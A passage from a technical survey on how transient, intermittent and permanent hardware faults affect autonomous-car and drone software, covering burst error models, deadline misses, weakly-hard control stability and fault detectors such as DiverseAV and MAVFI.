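Now suppose the errors come in bursts that average ten frames, so b is 0.1. To keep the share of wrong frames at 1 percent, a must be about 0.00101. A burst then starts every 1,000 frames on average, and 0.9⁴, or 66 percent, of bursts last at least five frames. Bursts of at least five frames therefore start every 1,524 frames on average, or about 51 seconds apart.

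| Average burst | Time between bursts of any length | Time between bursts of at least 5 frames |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 frames (independent errors) | 3.4 s | 10.7 years |
| 2 frames | 6.7 s | 107 s |
| 5 frames | 17 s | 41 s |
| 10 frames | 33 s | 51 s |
| 100 frames | 5.6 min | 5.8 min |

Accuracy is 99 percent in every row, but bursts of misses that average only two frames shorten the interval between runs of five misses from years to less than two minutes. Five misses in a row are enough for the tracker in the earlier example to delete a car.

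Real faults may not fit this model, because it holds a and b constant even as a chip heats up and cools down. Suppose a chip is hot 5 percent of the time and makes errors only then, getting 20 percent of frames wrong. The overall share of wrong frames is still 1 percent. Even if errors within the hot periods are independent, a run of five or more wrong frames starts every 130 seconds of hot running, or about every 43 minutes of driving. A test that reports only the average error rate can't distinguish this chip from one whose errors are spread evenly.

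### What independent bit flips leave out

Many fault-injection studies flip random bits independently. This is easy to do and is a reasonable first model for particle strikes. It fits intermittent faults less well, because they have a fixed location and depend on operating conditions.

A fault's location affects which bits change. Wang and colleagues found that errors tended to hit the same bit positions for a given faulty processor and test. In floating-point numbers, these were mostly in the fraction and seldom among the highest bits. The low-voltage errors in CREATE mostly hit high bits. The two results are compatible because CREATE's circuit adds integers at reduced voltage, while the Alibaba processors Wang and colleagues studied had defects at normal voltage. Flipping all bits with equal probability matches neither pattern, and could make a chip with errors in the low fraction bits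 look more dangerous than it is.

A fault in a fixed location can also produce errors in a regular pattern. Lei and colleagues traced one fault to a single GPU unit that put wrong values at regular intervals in the output of a matrix multiplication, often four in a row. In a neural network that processes camera images, such a fault could damage the same part of every image.

Intermittent errors may also depend on what the camera sees. One of ByteDance's GPUs made errors only when the input values were in certain ranges. If bright headlights pushed a network's activations into such a range, the errors would occur when another car was close. Random fault injection gives every scene the same error rate, so it would not reveal this connection.

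Xie and colleagues partly checked the shortcut on one Minecraft task. Equal error rates for all bits and rates from the circuit simulation gave similar trends in success, which suggests that the choice of bit position didn't matter much there. But both versions drew new random errors at each inference, so the check didn't cover errors that recur in one place or arrive in bursts. There is also no ready replacement for the shortcut, since Mitra and colleagues state that no accurate fault models exist for manufacturing defects.

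None of these studies ran a camera network on an intermittently faulty chip while the network's output steered a vehicle, so there are no measured values of a and b for real perception hardware, and no evidence of how they change with heat, voltage or the scene. Researchers could measure them by running recorded drives on a known defective GPU at several temperatures and comparing each frame's output with a healthy GPU's. The monitoring code would have to be light, because Zheng and colleagues found that heavy monitoring code lowered the error rates of two defective GPUs. A simulator could then replay the recorded error sequences in a closed-loop driving system, with the bursts intact.

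## Late or missing outputs: delay experiments and control with missed deadlines

Some hardware faults delay a correct result or stop it altogether, whereas a slow circuit that corrupts a calculation still lets the vehicle or robot get its command on time. Suppose an accelerator takes 20 ms per image and a new image arrives every 33 ms. If a check detects an error and the accelerator repeats the inference, the correct answer takes 40 ms and arrives after the next image. A hang produces no answer until a watchdog detects it, and a crash produces none until the software has restarted. In DriveFI's random processor tests, crashes and hangs were almost four times as common as silently changed commands. The Neural Compute Stick 2 needed a power cycle after each device failure, and the host waited five seconds before starting one.

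### From a short delay to a missed deadline

A controller runs in fixed cycles, and each run normally has to finish before the next one starts. In *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints*, Vreman, Pazzaglia and colleagues (2021) call a run that finishes later a deadline miss. Hardware faults can cause deadline misses, as can bursts of interrupts, slow memory accesses and temporary overload.

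A short delay in one module can become a long delay at the brakes. Autoware's planner runs ten times a second, so a detection that arrives 1 ms after a run has started waits 99 ms for the next one. A retry that takes a few milliseconds may therefore not delay braking at all, or may delay it by a tenth of a second. *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), a position paper, argues for this reason that engineers must limit the total delay from sensor to actuator, even if every module meets its own deadline.

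*Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a vehicle test of the driving network DriveVA, which had to deliver each plan within 1.2 seconds. Its median inference time met that limit while the car was parked, but on the test loop the median end-to-end delay was 1.50 seconds over 622 plans.

To convert a delay to distance, Weng and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*, add a term to the stopping distance:

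d = v² / (2a) + v · L

Here v is the speed, a is the strongest deceleration and L is the delay. With the deceleration of 4.7 m/s² used earlier, a car travelling at 33.5 m/s needs 119 m to stop if there is no delay. A delay of 100 ms adds 3.35 m, or less than 3 percent. A five-second wait for a watchdog adds 168 m, which more than doubles the stopping distance.

### Hold, zero, extrapolate or fall back

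While the new output is missing, the simplest choices are to hold the last command or set the command to zero. *To zero or to hold control inputs with lossy links?* (Schenato, 2009) compared the two for commands lost on a network and found that neither is better in general, even for systems with a single variable.

Suppose, for example, that a car is travelling at 33.5 m/s through a motorway bend with a radius of 500 m when the steering commands stop. If the steering goes to zero, the car continues straight and is 1.1 m off its path after one second, beyond DriveFI's 0.80 m limit for staying in the lane. If the steering holds its last value, the car follows the bend correctly. But if the bend ends just as the commands stop, holding the steering produces the 1.1 m error and zero steering is correct. Similarly, setting the pedal commands to zero releases the brakes of a car that is stopping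 for a pedestrian, while holding them keeps the throttle open if a pedestrian appears just after the commands stop.

A third choice is to extrapolate. A planner usually produces a path that reaches several seconds ahead, so the controller can keep following the old path and correct the car's position along it. The driving network in *SWIFT* (2026) produces a four-second plan of 40 points ten times a second, so if one plan fails to arrive, 3.9 seconds of the previous one remain. *Beyond Planning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a learned controller designed for this kind of operation. It runs every 50 ms on stored camera and lidar features and the car's current speed and turning rate, and each cycle takes 3.8 ms.

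Such a controller would steer correctly through the exit of the bend, because the old path already includes that stretch of road. It would not react to a pedestrian who appeared after the last plan. It also helps only if perception or planning has stalled. If the controller itself hangs, the actuators receive no new commands and can only hold the last one or go to zero.

The fourth choice is a fallback, such as a separate system that brings the car to a stop. *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* treats one as necessary, because a design that tolerates rare deadline misses will eventually miss a deadline. A fallback must run on hardware that the fault has not stopped, and it takes time to work. If the car starts braking at 4.7 m/s² as soon as the main computer hangs, it travels 109 m in the next five seconds and is still moving at 10 m/s.

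### Delayed commands in simulated cars

*AVFI*, a 2018 paper by Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, reports an early closed-loop test of delay. The paper introduced a fault-injection tool of the same name, a forerunner of DriveFI. In the test, a driving network steered a simulated car through a town using a single front camera, and the researchers delayed its outputs by 5, 10, 20 or 30 frames on the way to the actuators. At 15 frames a second, these delays last 0.33, 0.67, 1.33 and 2 seconds.

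Traffic violations per kilometre, which include lane violations, driving on the kerb and collisions, rose significantly with the delay. The two-page paper shows the increase only in a plot, without exact rates. The shortest delay was a third of a second, so the results don't show what happens when only one or two frames are lost.

Weng and Yun tested shorter delays on another camera-based network in the same simulator, CARLA, with the car following its previous command until the new one arrived. With delays of up to 100 ms, the car completed at least 11 of its 12 runs in every configuration. Collisions increased sharply at 150 ms. At 200 ms, the car completed at most one run in 12, and 83 to 100 percent of runs included a collision. Twelve runs per configuration are too few to estimate exact rates, but the change is large enough to be clear.

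*SWIFT* reports a larger test, in which the car drove 220 simulated routes three times at each delay. The car again held its last throttle, brake and steering commands until the new ones took effect. The driving score, out of 100, combines route progress with penalties for infractions.

| Delay | Driving score | Successful runs out of 660 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 80.3 | 372 (56%) |
| 100 ms | 75.6 | 344 (52%) |
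| 500 ms | 50.2 | 110 (17%) |
| 1,000 ms | 11.3 | 6 (1%) |

The network started its next decision only after the previous command had taken effect, so longer delays also made it decide less often. A one-second delay reduced it from ten decisions a second to one. At 100 ms it still made ten decisions a second, so the loss of about five points there comes from the delay alone. Weng and Yun likewise lengthened the control cycle to match their longer delays.

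Weng and Yun's car completed almost no runs at a delay of 200 ms, while the car in *SWIFT* still succeeded on a sixth of its routes at 500 ms. The networks, routes and definitions of success differ, so neither result gives a general limit for a safe delay.

In both 2026 tests, and apparently in AVFI too, the delay applied throughout the run, so the results apply to a computer that is always slow. A retry delays one output and a restart removes a block of them, but the computer then returns to its previous speed. A car that cannot drive with a constant 200 ms delay might easily cope with a single output arriving 200 ms late on a clear road.

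### Dropped frames and processor faults in FaultGene

*FaultGene* comes closer to occasional faults, because its test bench loses individual camera frames. The bench delays the timestamps of the sensor data and counts a frame as dropped if the delay exceeds what the perception network can tolerate. The table gives the share of successful runs. A language model wrote the tests for the last column, and engineers prepared the tests for the other columns by hand.

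| Frames dropped | Following a vehicle | Sharp turn | Overtaking | Overtaking, generated tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.6% | 100% | 97.1% | 94.8% |
| 2% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 87.5% | 85.3% |
| 5% | 97.9% | 96.3% | 73.8% | 71.7% |
| 10% | 94.2% | 88.8% | 54.6% | 62.3% |

At ten frames a second, a drop rate of 2 percent removes one frame every five seconds on average. That made one overtaking run in eight fail, but vehicle following was almost unaffected. The paper reports only the average drop rate, not how many frames were missing in a row. A simpler network that steers directly from the front camera completed 90.3 percent of lane-following runs and 84.6 percent of sharp turns at the highest rate.

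In separate computing tests, *FaultGene* flipped one, three or five bits in processor registers while the perception, planning or control software was running. Faults in perception did the least harm and faults in control did the most. The paper plots the success rates but does not give exact figures.

A flipped bit can make an output wrong, late or missing, and the success rate does not distinguish between them, so the computing results can't show how much of the harm came from delay. The paper also lists as a limitation that the generator does not account for timing when generating tests.

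### How many misses a controller can tolerate

In control theory, a "weakly hard" system may miss some deadlines, but only within a fixed limit, such as a maximum number of misses in a row or in any window of, say, 20 cycles. *Leveraging Weakly-hard Constraints for Improving System Fault Tolerance* (2020) uses this allowance to make time for protection against hardware faults. If the controller can tolerate an occasional missed deadline, the computer can use that time to repeat a faulty calculation while the last command stays in force.

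To find the limit, one compares how fast the system drifts without new commands with how fast the controller corrects it. Let x be the car's distance from the lane centre. Suppose x grows by a factor of 1.2 in every missed cycle and shrinks to 0.3 of its value in every successful one. After m misses and one success, the distance is:

x_new = 0.3 · 1.2^m · x

If the pattern repeats, the car returns to the lane centre only if 0.3 · 1.2^m is less than 1.

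| Misses before each success | Growth during the gap | Change after the success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 2.49 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 2.99 | 0.90 |
| 7 | 3.58 | 1.07 |

The system is stable with up to six misses. With seven, the car ends each round further from the centre than it did the round before. *Convergence Rate Abstractions for Weakly-Hard Real-Time Control* (2019) proves more generally that a system is stable if the product of the growth factors stays below a bound that shrinks exponentially.

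But a car with a stable controller can still leave its lane. If it starts 0.30 m from the centre, six misses take it to 0.90 m, beyond the 0.80 m limit. The next success brings it back to 0.27 m, and the sequence counts as stable because the deviation eventually disappears. The stability calculation doesn't include lane edges or other cars, so the car could still hit something during the misses.

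Real systems have several variables that affect one another, such as position, heading and speed, so matrices replace the two factors. *Control-System Stability Under Consecutive Deadline Misses Constraints* (Maggio, Hamann and colleagues, 2020) uses one matrix for a successful cycle and another for a missed one. It calculates their joint spectral radius, the long-run growth factor per step in the worst sequence that the limit allows. The system is stable if this is below 1. The calculation has to cover sequences because two matrices that each shrink the deviation when repeated can enlarge it when they alternate.

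The result also depends on what happens to the late calculation. The computer can stop it and start a new one ("kill"), let it finish and skip the next run ("skip-next"), or let it finish while the next run also starts ("queue"). Maggio and colleagues applied the method to the motor of an electric steering system and to an artificial system that is unstable without control. The table lists the largest number of consecutive misses for which they could prove stability.

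| Command during the miss | Late calculation | Steering motor | Unstable system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Kill | Any number | 1 |
| Zero | Skip-next | 17 | 1 |
| Zero | Queue | 1 | 1 |
| Hold | Kill | 2 | 5 |
| Hold | Skip-next | 1 | 2 |
| Hold | Queue | 0 | 0 |

Zero is better for the motor, which settles by itself when the controller does nothing, while hold is better for the unstable system, at least with kill or skip-next. Kill allows the most misses for both systems, but the computer must then undo every change the unfinished calculation has made, which Maggio and colleagues consider risky and often impractical in industry.

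The motor's control cycle lasts only 10 microseconds, so the 17 misses span 0.17 ms, in which a car at 33.5 m/s travels less than 6 mm. The result applies to the currents in the motor, not to a planner that misses 17 camera frames.

### What happens during a long gap

In *Stability and Performance Analysis of Control Systems Subject to Bursts of Deadline Misses*, Vreman, Cervin and Maggio (2021) measured how badly a system behaves before it recovers. They cite an industrial survey in which many systems had outages of more than ten cycles, and name resets after hardware faults as one cause.

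The test system was a pendulum that a rotating arm balances upright, with a control cycle of 10 ms. The experiment blocked 20 cycles in a row, or 0.2 seconds, and was repeated 500 times for each strategy. Performance was measured by a weighted sum of squared deviations and control effort. When the arm held its last command, this sum rose to 34 times its normal level with kill and 44 times with skip-next, because a held command keeps pushing the pendulum away from the upright position. When the command went to zero, the sum rose only about fourfold with either strategy.

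Simulations of 133 standard industrial processes gave the opposite result: holding the last command worked better than setting it to zero. These processes are stable without control, but Vreman and colleagues simulated them with slowly changing disturbances, so the last command was usually still close to what was needed. After ten missed deadlines, some types of process needed around 20 successful cycles to return to normal, and others needed more. A vehicle may likewise behave abnormally for longer than the outage.

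In both tests, the choice between hold and zero mattered more than how the late calculation was handled. The simulations also cover only linear systems, in which doubling a deviation doubles the response, so they exclude cases such as a tyre starting to skid.

### Why average latency is a poor guide

Maggio and colleagues report that engineers design many industrial systems for the average running time plus a safety margin. Missed deadlines then tend to cluster in short periods of overload or after a fault.

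Average latency can completely hide a period without outputs. Suppose a computer answers in 20 ms at 30 frames a second but hangs for five seconds once an hour. It loses 150 of 108,000 frames. The lost frames have no latency to measure, so the average over the answers that arrived is still 20 ms.

The share of missed deadlines is more informative but leaves out their order. In the lane example, if one success follows every six misses, the deviation stays below three times its starting value. Sixty misses followed by ten successes give the same share, and in both cases the calculated deviation after 70 cycles is a third of its starting value. But during the 60 misses, the deviation grows by a factor of 56,000, so a real car would have left the road long before the first success.

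During a restart, one missed deadline is almost certain to be followed by another. Assuming that misses are independent therefore wrongly makes long runs of them look almost impossible, as it does with wrong frames.

### A stale correct output or a fresh wrong one

The error in an old output grows only as fast as the scene changes, while a new output can be wrong by any amount immediately. On a straight, empty road, a steering command that is half a second old is still nearly right. A false command that accelerates the car sideways at 3 m/s² is clearly worse, because it moves the car 0.80 m in 0.73 seconds.

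The order reverses when something changes suddenly, because a new output with a small error is then much better than a correct one from before the change. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road just after the last output. If the next output comes half a second late, a car at 33.5 m/s travels 17 m before it starts to brake. If it arrives on time but places the pedestrian 2 m too far away, the car can brake immediately and loses about 2 m of stopping room.

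*SWIFT* tests a driving network that combines a memory of the scene, 1.0 to 1.9 seconds old, with features from the current camera images. Blocking the current features lowered the driving score from 80.3 to 69.5 and success in emergency-braking scenarios from 88 to 62 percent. The older information was enough for much of the drive but less useful in emergencies. The test may exaggerate the loss, because the network had learned to rely on both sources.

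A late output can also be wrong if the software treats it as new. If a car is approaching a stationary obstacle at 33.5 m/s, a distance estimate that is 100 ms old is 3.35 m too long. A timestamp lets the software subtract the distance the car has travelled since, or reject the output if it is too old. Timestamps don't reveal silent corruption, because a silently corrupted output carries a normal timestamp.

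Repeating a suspicious calculation therefore replaces an error of unknown size with a delay that the system can measure. With the accelerator from the start of this section, the second inference takes 20 ms, which adds 0.67 m of travel at 33.5 m/s. If the answer just misses the planner's next run, waiting for the following one adds at most another 3.35 m.

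## Detecting the error before the vehicle acts: DiverseAV and MAVFI

Repeating a suspicious calculation helps only if a check finds the error while there is still time to act. ISO 26262 calls this time the fault-tolerant time interval, which *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) defines as the minimum time from a fault to a possible hazardous event. Researchers have tested two kinds of check in closed-loop simulation. DiverseAV compares the commands of two copies of a car's driving software, and MAVFI looks for implausible values inside a drone's software.

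### Detection time plus reaction time

A safety mechanism is fast enough if it meets this condition:

detection time + reaction time < fault-tolerant time interval

Detection time runs from the fault to the alarm, and reaction time from the alarm until the vehicle is safe.

Suppose a false throttle command can cause a hazard after 1.3 seconds. The detector raises an alarm after five suspicious frames. A fallback system then needs 0.3 seconds to take control and must brake for 0.6 seconds before the danger passes.

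| Step | At 30 frames a second | At 10 frames a second |
|---|---|---|
| Five suspicious frames | 0.17 s | 0.50 s |
| Fallback takes control | 0.30 s | 0.30 s |
| Fallback brakes | 0.60 s | 0.60 s |
| Total | 1.07 s | 1.40 s |

The same detector is fast enough at 30 frames a second, when it has up to 11 frames to detect a fault, but too slow at 10 frames a second, when it has only three. Checking a reference image once a second would be too slow at either rate, because a fault that occurs just after one check would go undetected for almost a second.

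The interval has to be a minimum because some errors cause a hazard sooner than average. In the STAFI tests, errors that steered the car to the right took 1.32 seconds on average to cause a hazard, so a mechanism that needs 1.3 seconds would probably have been too late for many of them.

Traffic also changes the interval. In DriveFI's highway example, another car's lane change shortened it from 1.25 to 0.14 seconds. The fallback above needs longer than that to take control, so even instant detection would come too late. In such moments, the design has to keep the wrong command from reaching the actuators, for example by a vote among several computers.

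*A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) reports that ISO 26262 calls for engineers to identify and divide the fault tolerant time interval but gives little guidance on how. Engineers can record exactly when a fault occurs in a test, but the usual way of deciding when the hazardous event begins is subjective, according to *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*.

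### Two agents and alternate frames

The standard way to catch silent corruption is to run the software on two computers and compare the results. DiverseAV, which Jha and colleagues presented in 2022, needs only one computer. It runs two copies of the driving software, called agents, as separate programs and gives them alternate frames. In the tested version, the car follows the command of whichever agent received the latest frame, and a monitor compares the two agents' throttle, brake and steering commands.

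The comparison works because the scene hardly changes from one frame to the next. In the KITTI driving dataset, recorded at 10 frames a second, the centre of an object's bounding box typically moves by 5 pixels between frames, in images about 1,240 pixels wide. Two fault-free agents should therefore produce nearly the same command.

The bits change much more than the scene does. If a grey pixel brightens from 95 to 96, its binary value changes from 01011111 to 01100000, so six of its eight bits flip. Across three colour channels, that is 18 of 24 bits. In KITTI's images, the median change is 8 of 24 bits per pixel.

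This difference hardly matters for a transient fault, because the fault hits only one agent and the other agent's command serves as a reference. A permanent fault affects both agents, because they share a processor. Suppose a defect forces the bit worth 32 to 1. It turns a 95 in one agent into 127 but leaves a 96 in the other unchanged, so the agents make different errors and their commands diverge. If both agents received the same frame, they would make the same error and their commands would match.

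Since some disagreement is normal, the monitor needs thresholds. Jha and colleagues recorded three long drives without faults and stored the largest difference between the agents' commands for each combination of speed and acceleration. For steering, they used the car's turning rate and how fast that rate was changing. The monitor averages the differences over a short window because the agents can briefly disagree when the plan changes, such as from braking to accelerating.

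The window's length determines whether the monitor can catch a brief error. Suppose both agents command a throttle of 0.3 and a fault changes a single command to 0.6. That command differs by 0.3 from the commands just before and after it. The average disagreement is 0.2 over three differences but only 0.015 over 40, which normal variation could easily hide. Jha and colleagues tried windows from 3 to 40 and got the best results with 3, which spans 75 milliseconds at their simulator's 40 frames a second.

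### Thirty-seven hazardous runs

The test used CARLA and a driving network that turns images from three front cameras into a short path for a PID controller to follow. Jha and colleagues chose three dangerous situations: the car ahead brakes hard, another car cuts in, and two cars collide ahead. They counted a run as hazardous if the car crashed or strayed more than 2 m from its normal path.

None of the faults in the ordinary processor (CPU) had this effect, though many crashed the software. Six of 1,500 transient faults in the graphics processor (GPU) had this effect. Another 1,539 runs had permanent GPU faults, which corrupted every result of one type of instruction, and 31 of these runs were hazardous.

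The next table compares DiverseAV with two alternatives. Precision is the share of alarms that came in hazardous runs, and recall is the share of hazardous runs that raised an alarm.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| DiverseAV | 0.87 | 0.873 |
| One agent, with outlier detection on its commands | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| Two agents on separate processors, same frames | 0.18 | 0.84 |

The outlier detector compares each command with the same agent's previous one. This is a poor reference because normal driving also involves sudden changes and the controller can smooth a faulty command until it looks normal. In one run with a permanent fault, the single agent's throttle had no visible anomaly, while the outputs of DiverseAV's two agents clearly differed.

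Full duplication had recall similar to DiverseAV's, but more than four in five of its alarms were for harmless faults. Two agents with identical inputs normally produce nearly identical outputs, so the alarm thresholds are presumably tighter and small harmless errors exceed them.

DiverseAV's figures come from the best of the settings that the researchers tried, so a fresh test might give slightly worse ones. They also don't quite match the paper's count of four missed hazards in 37 hazardous runs, which would be a recall of 0.89. More importantly, 31 of the 37 runs involved permanent faults. The study is therefore good evidence that alternate frames can reveal a permanent fault, but six runs are too few to show much about transient ones. The researchers injected no intermittent faults, though one that lasted for several frames would affect both agents, as a permanent fault does.

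DiverseAV raised no false alarms in 150 fault-free runs. Those runs total 75 to 150 minutes of driving, so by the rule of thumb used earlier, the true rate could still be more than one false alarm an hour.

### The time between alarm and collision

Jha and colleagues define the lead time as the time from the alarm to the collision and describe it as significantly longer than 1.0 second. They cite braking reaction times of 0.82 seconds for people and 0.85 seconds for automated vehicles. A lead of exactly one second would be too short in most cases, because an automated vehicle would have only 0.15 seconds left after reacting. Braking at 4.7 m/s² for that long would reduce its speed by 0.7 m/s.

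The lead times also come mostly from permanent faults, which caused 17 of the 19 collisions. Such a fault can make the agents disagree long before the other car brakes or cuts in, whereas a transient fault may occur during the emergency. Jha and colleagues assumed a fallback would take over after an alarm but did not simulate one, so the test doesn't show how many collisions a fallback would have prevented.

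### Half the frames and twice the memory

DiverseAV uses about as much computing power as a single agent, because each agent processes half the frames, but it needs twice as much main memory (862 MB instead of 431 MB) and GPU memory (396 MB instead of 198 MB). The second copy of the weights could help detect memory errors, because a corrupted weight in one agent's copy would leave the other agent intact, and their commands should then differ. Jha and colleagues did not test this, because they assumed that error-correcting codes protect the memory.

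The lower frame rate did little harm in the simulator, where each agent still received 20 frames a second. Without faults, the car stayed within 0.5 m of its usual path and had no collisions. The lower rate would do more harm in software with a tracker. At 30 frames a second, a tracker that needs three consecutive detections confirms an object 67 milliseconds after first detecting it. If the tracker receives only every other frame, confirmation takes 133 milliseconds, and a car at 33.5 m/s travels 2.2 m farther during the added delay. For systems with little margin, Jha and colleagues suggest giving some frames to both agents, which requires more computing power.

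Some faults escape detection because they corrupt both agents in similar ways, so the commands agree even though both are wrong. The four missed hazards correspond to about one in 800 runs, a rate the paper rounds to 0.001. When DiverseAV raises an alarm, it can't tell which agent is wrong, so it can't continue with the unaffected one.

### One bit flip per flight

In *MAVFI*, Hsiao, Wan and colleagues (2021) looked for errors before they reach the final command on small drones, for which extra computers are a heavy burden. They estimated that flights with tripled hardware would take 1.06 times as long as flights with their check on one drone, and 1.91 times as long on a smaller one.

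In their simulator, a drone flies to a target around obstacles it doesn't know in advance. Perception turns depth-camera images into a point cloud, adds it to a three-dimensional map of occupied space and checks for upcoming collisions. Planning finds a path through the free space, and a PID controller follows it. The researchers ran 100 flights without faults and 100 for each program, flipping one bit in that program per flight.

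Errors in the point cloud or the map had almost no effect. If a bit flip marks one occupied cell as free, the cells around it are still marked as occupied, so the drone still avoids the obstacle. Errors in planning and control lengthened flights by up to 57.3 percent and reduced the success rate by up to 8 percent. A single wrong waypoint can send the drone in the wrong direction, and no neighbouring values compensate for it. In perception, only errors in the collision check had a larger effect. The check outputs a warning with no overlapping data to compensate for an error, and a false warning can cause an unnecessary detour or a crash.

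Hsiao and colleagues conclude that planning and control are more critical than perception. The difference in flight times supports this better than the difference in success rates does. With 100 flights per program and a normal success rate of 95 percent, a drop of about 8 points is the smallest that can be distinguished from chance.

### Checking for sudden changes

MAVFI's detectors monitor the values that pass between the drone's programs, such as waypoints, velocities and the estimated time to collision. They ignore the fraction bits of each number, because a flip there changes the number very little, and use only the sign and exponent. The detectors calculate how much these two parts have changed since the previous value. For example, a speed that rises from 2.1 to 2.3 m/s keeps the same exponent, so the change is zero. A bit flip that turns 2.1 into 8.4 raises the exponent by two.

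Hsiao and colleagues compared two detectors:

- The Gaussian detector keeps a running mean and standard deviation for each value. If a change is too many standard deviations from the mean, the drone repeats the stage that produced it.
- The autoencoder is a small neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct normal combinations of changes. If the reconstruction is poor, the drone repeats the control stage.

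The table gives the share of successful flights in four environments. Each share measured with faults present comes from 300 flights, and the faults are divided equally among perception, planning and control.

| | Factory | Farm | Sparse obstacles | Dense obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 100% | 100% | 95.0% | 85.0% |
| Fault, no protection | 91.7% | 97.3% | 88.3% | 75.3% |
| Fault, Gaussian detector | 98.7% | 99.3% | 94.3% | 83.0% |
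| Fault, autoencoder | 99.3% | 100% | 95.0% | 84.7% |

Faults did the most harm among dense obstacles, where there is little room for a detour. There, the longest successful flight with a fault took 93.3 percent longer than normal, and the autoencoder reduced this excess to about 20 percent. The autoencoder did slightly better than the Gaussian detector in every environment. Hsiao and colleagues attribute this to the autoencoder checking several values together, since a corrupted velocity can be within its normal range but not fit the waypoint.

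Recovery also takes time. The drone needs about 289 milliseconds to rebuild its map, 83 to plan a new path and 0.46 to recompute a control command. At 2.8 m/s, it travels 0.8 m while rebuilding the map and about a millimetre while recomputing the command.

According to the paper, the drone abandons a corrupted waypoint after an alarm. This would explain why the autoencoder also helps after planning errors, even though repeating only the control stage would not correct a wrong path.

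### Does position in the pipeline matter?

Later work on cars partly supports the finding. In Gan and colleagues' tests of Autoware, no perception errors reached the vehicle's commands, while all errors from the decision-making program did. But four of the other planning and control programs let through less than 1 percent of errors. The localization program that matches lidar data to the map let through 23.4 percent, even though localization comes early in the pipeline.

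A program's position is therefore only a rough guide, and it matters more whether later steps have other data that can override the error. Autoware combines camera and lidar data, and a later step adds the raw lidar points again. A car that relies on cameras alone has no such backup. DriveFI's results on Apollo also show that a perception error can be critical if it occurs after the sensor data are combined, or when a pedestrian first comes into view.

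DiverseAV's experiment is another exception. GPU faults caused all the hazardous runs. The GPU ran the camera network, which produces the path directly, so perception and planning are not separate stages and no later module can compare the network's output with other data.

The finding also depends on how often faults hit each stage. MAVFI gave every stage the same number of faults, but accidental faults are more likely to hit code that runs longer. In a similar drone, Wan and colleagues measured 688 milliseconds per cycle for perception and localization, and 183 for planning and control. They report that the average failure rate was more than twice as high after faults in planning and control as after faults in perception and localization. If it was exactly twice as high and faults occurred at a constant rate while code was running, perception and localization would cause about two-thirds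 of failures. Planning and control would cause the majority only if their failure rate were at least 3.8 times as high.

### Protection by stage

Wan and colleagues use the difference between stages to save computing power. They protect perception and localization with software that looks for outliers, and run planning and control on duplicate hardware, with saved data from which a program can restart after a fault. Planning and control take little computing time, so duplicating them adds little computation.

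They compared this design with uniform protection in Autoware. The distances in the table are how far a car at 33.5 m/s travels during the extra delay.

| Protection | Extra delay | Extra distance | Extra computing energy | Errors that reached the commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 46.5% |
| Outlier detection everywhere | 81 ms | 2.7 m | 33% | 24.2% |
| Running everything twice | 183 ms | 6.1 m | 75% | 11.7% |
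| Three computers with a vote | 0 ms | 0 m | 170% | 0% |
| Two computers with saved states | 446 ms | 14.9 m | 92% | 0% |
| Protection by stage | 9 ms | 0.3 m | 4% | 0% |

Wan and colleagues argue that this result can satisfy the strictest automotive safety level, but a rate of zero in an injection test can't establish that. They don't give the number of faults used to calculate the rate, and the safety level limits failures per hour.

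Outlier detection did poorly mainly because of false alarms in the late stages. In the program that issues Autoware's final commands, Gan and colleagues traced 97.3 percent of protection failures to such alarms. In these cases, the input really had changed suddenly, and the detector replaced it with an average of recent values.

Mistaking a correct command for an error is dangerous because sudden changes are normal in an emergency. Suppose the commanded deceleration has been close to zero for ten frames when a pedestrian steps into the road and the planner commands 6 m/s². A detector that replaces outliers with the recent average would cancel the braking. Repeating the calculation is safer, since a fault-free computer would produce 6 m/s² again and confirm the command.

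MAVFI's detectors use repetition, and the simulated drone flew well with them. But the obstacles in the simulation did not move, so the test provides little evidence of how the detectors would handle sudden changes in traffic.

### Three networks and regular restarts

A system can also restart its networks on a schedule instead of waiting for an alarm. *Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems* (Wen, Mendonça and colleagues, 2025) combines scheduled restarts with a vote. The simulated car ran three versions of the object detector YOLOv5 and accepted a result if at least two agreed. Otherwise, it kept its speed and steering. Every three seconds, the system reloaded one network from a safe copy, which took half a second on average.

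The researchers corrupted the networks' weights at random times, on average eight seconds apart. On eight routes of about 30 seconds, with five runs each, the car had no collisions with regular restarts. Without them, it crashed in 33 of 40 runs. On one route, they also varied the time between restarts:

| Time between restarts | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|
| 3 s | 0 of 5 |
| 5 s | 1 of 5 |
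| 7 s | 2 of 5 |
| 9 s | 3 of 5 |
| No regular restarts | 4 of 5 |

Each row has only five runs, but the trend fits how the design works. Voting masks the first corrupted network, and a restart has to repair it before a second one fails. The restarts can therefore be much slower than the fault-tolerant time interval, as long as two healthy networks remain.

The simulation made the repair easier than it would be in a real car, because Wen and colleagues gave corrupted networks priority in two-thirds of the restarts. A real system wouldn't normally know which network was corrupted. If the priority means a two-thirds chance of choosing the corrupted network each time, that network waits about 3 seconds on average for its restart, compared with 7.5 seconds if the choice among the three were random.

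The corruption was also far more frequent than natural faults would be, so the test measures how well the design tolerates constant corruption rather than the risk on the road. The weights took random values between −100 and 300, which probably produces more obvious errors than many single bit flips do.

Voting is also weaker because the networks' mistakes are correlated. In a separate test on traffic signs, Wen and colleagues found that pairs of different networks shared about 44 percent of their errors on average, even without a fault.

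They also calculated how reliable such systems would be with much rarer faults and a restart every 300 seconds. Reliability was 96.7 percent with two networks and 95.3 percent with three. The two-network system did better because it produces no output when its networks disagree, and the calculation doesn't count a missing output as an error. In a moving car, a missing output is a missed deadline, so the third network may be more useful than these figures indicate.

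### Early alarms and late alarms

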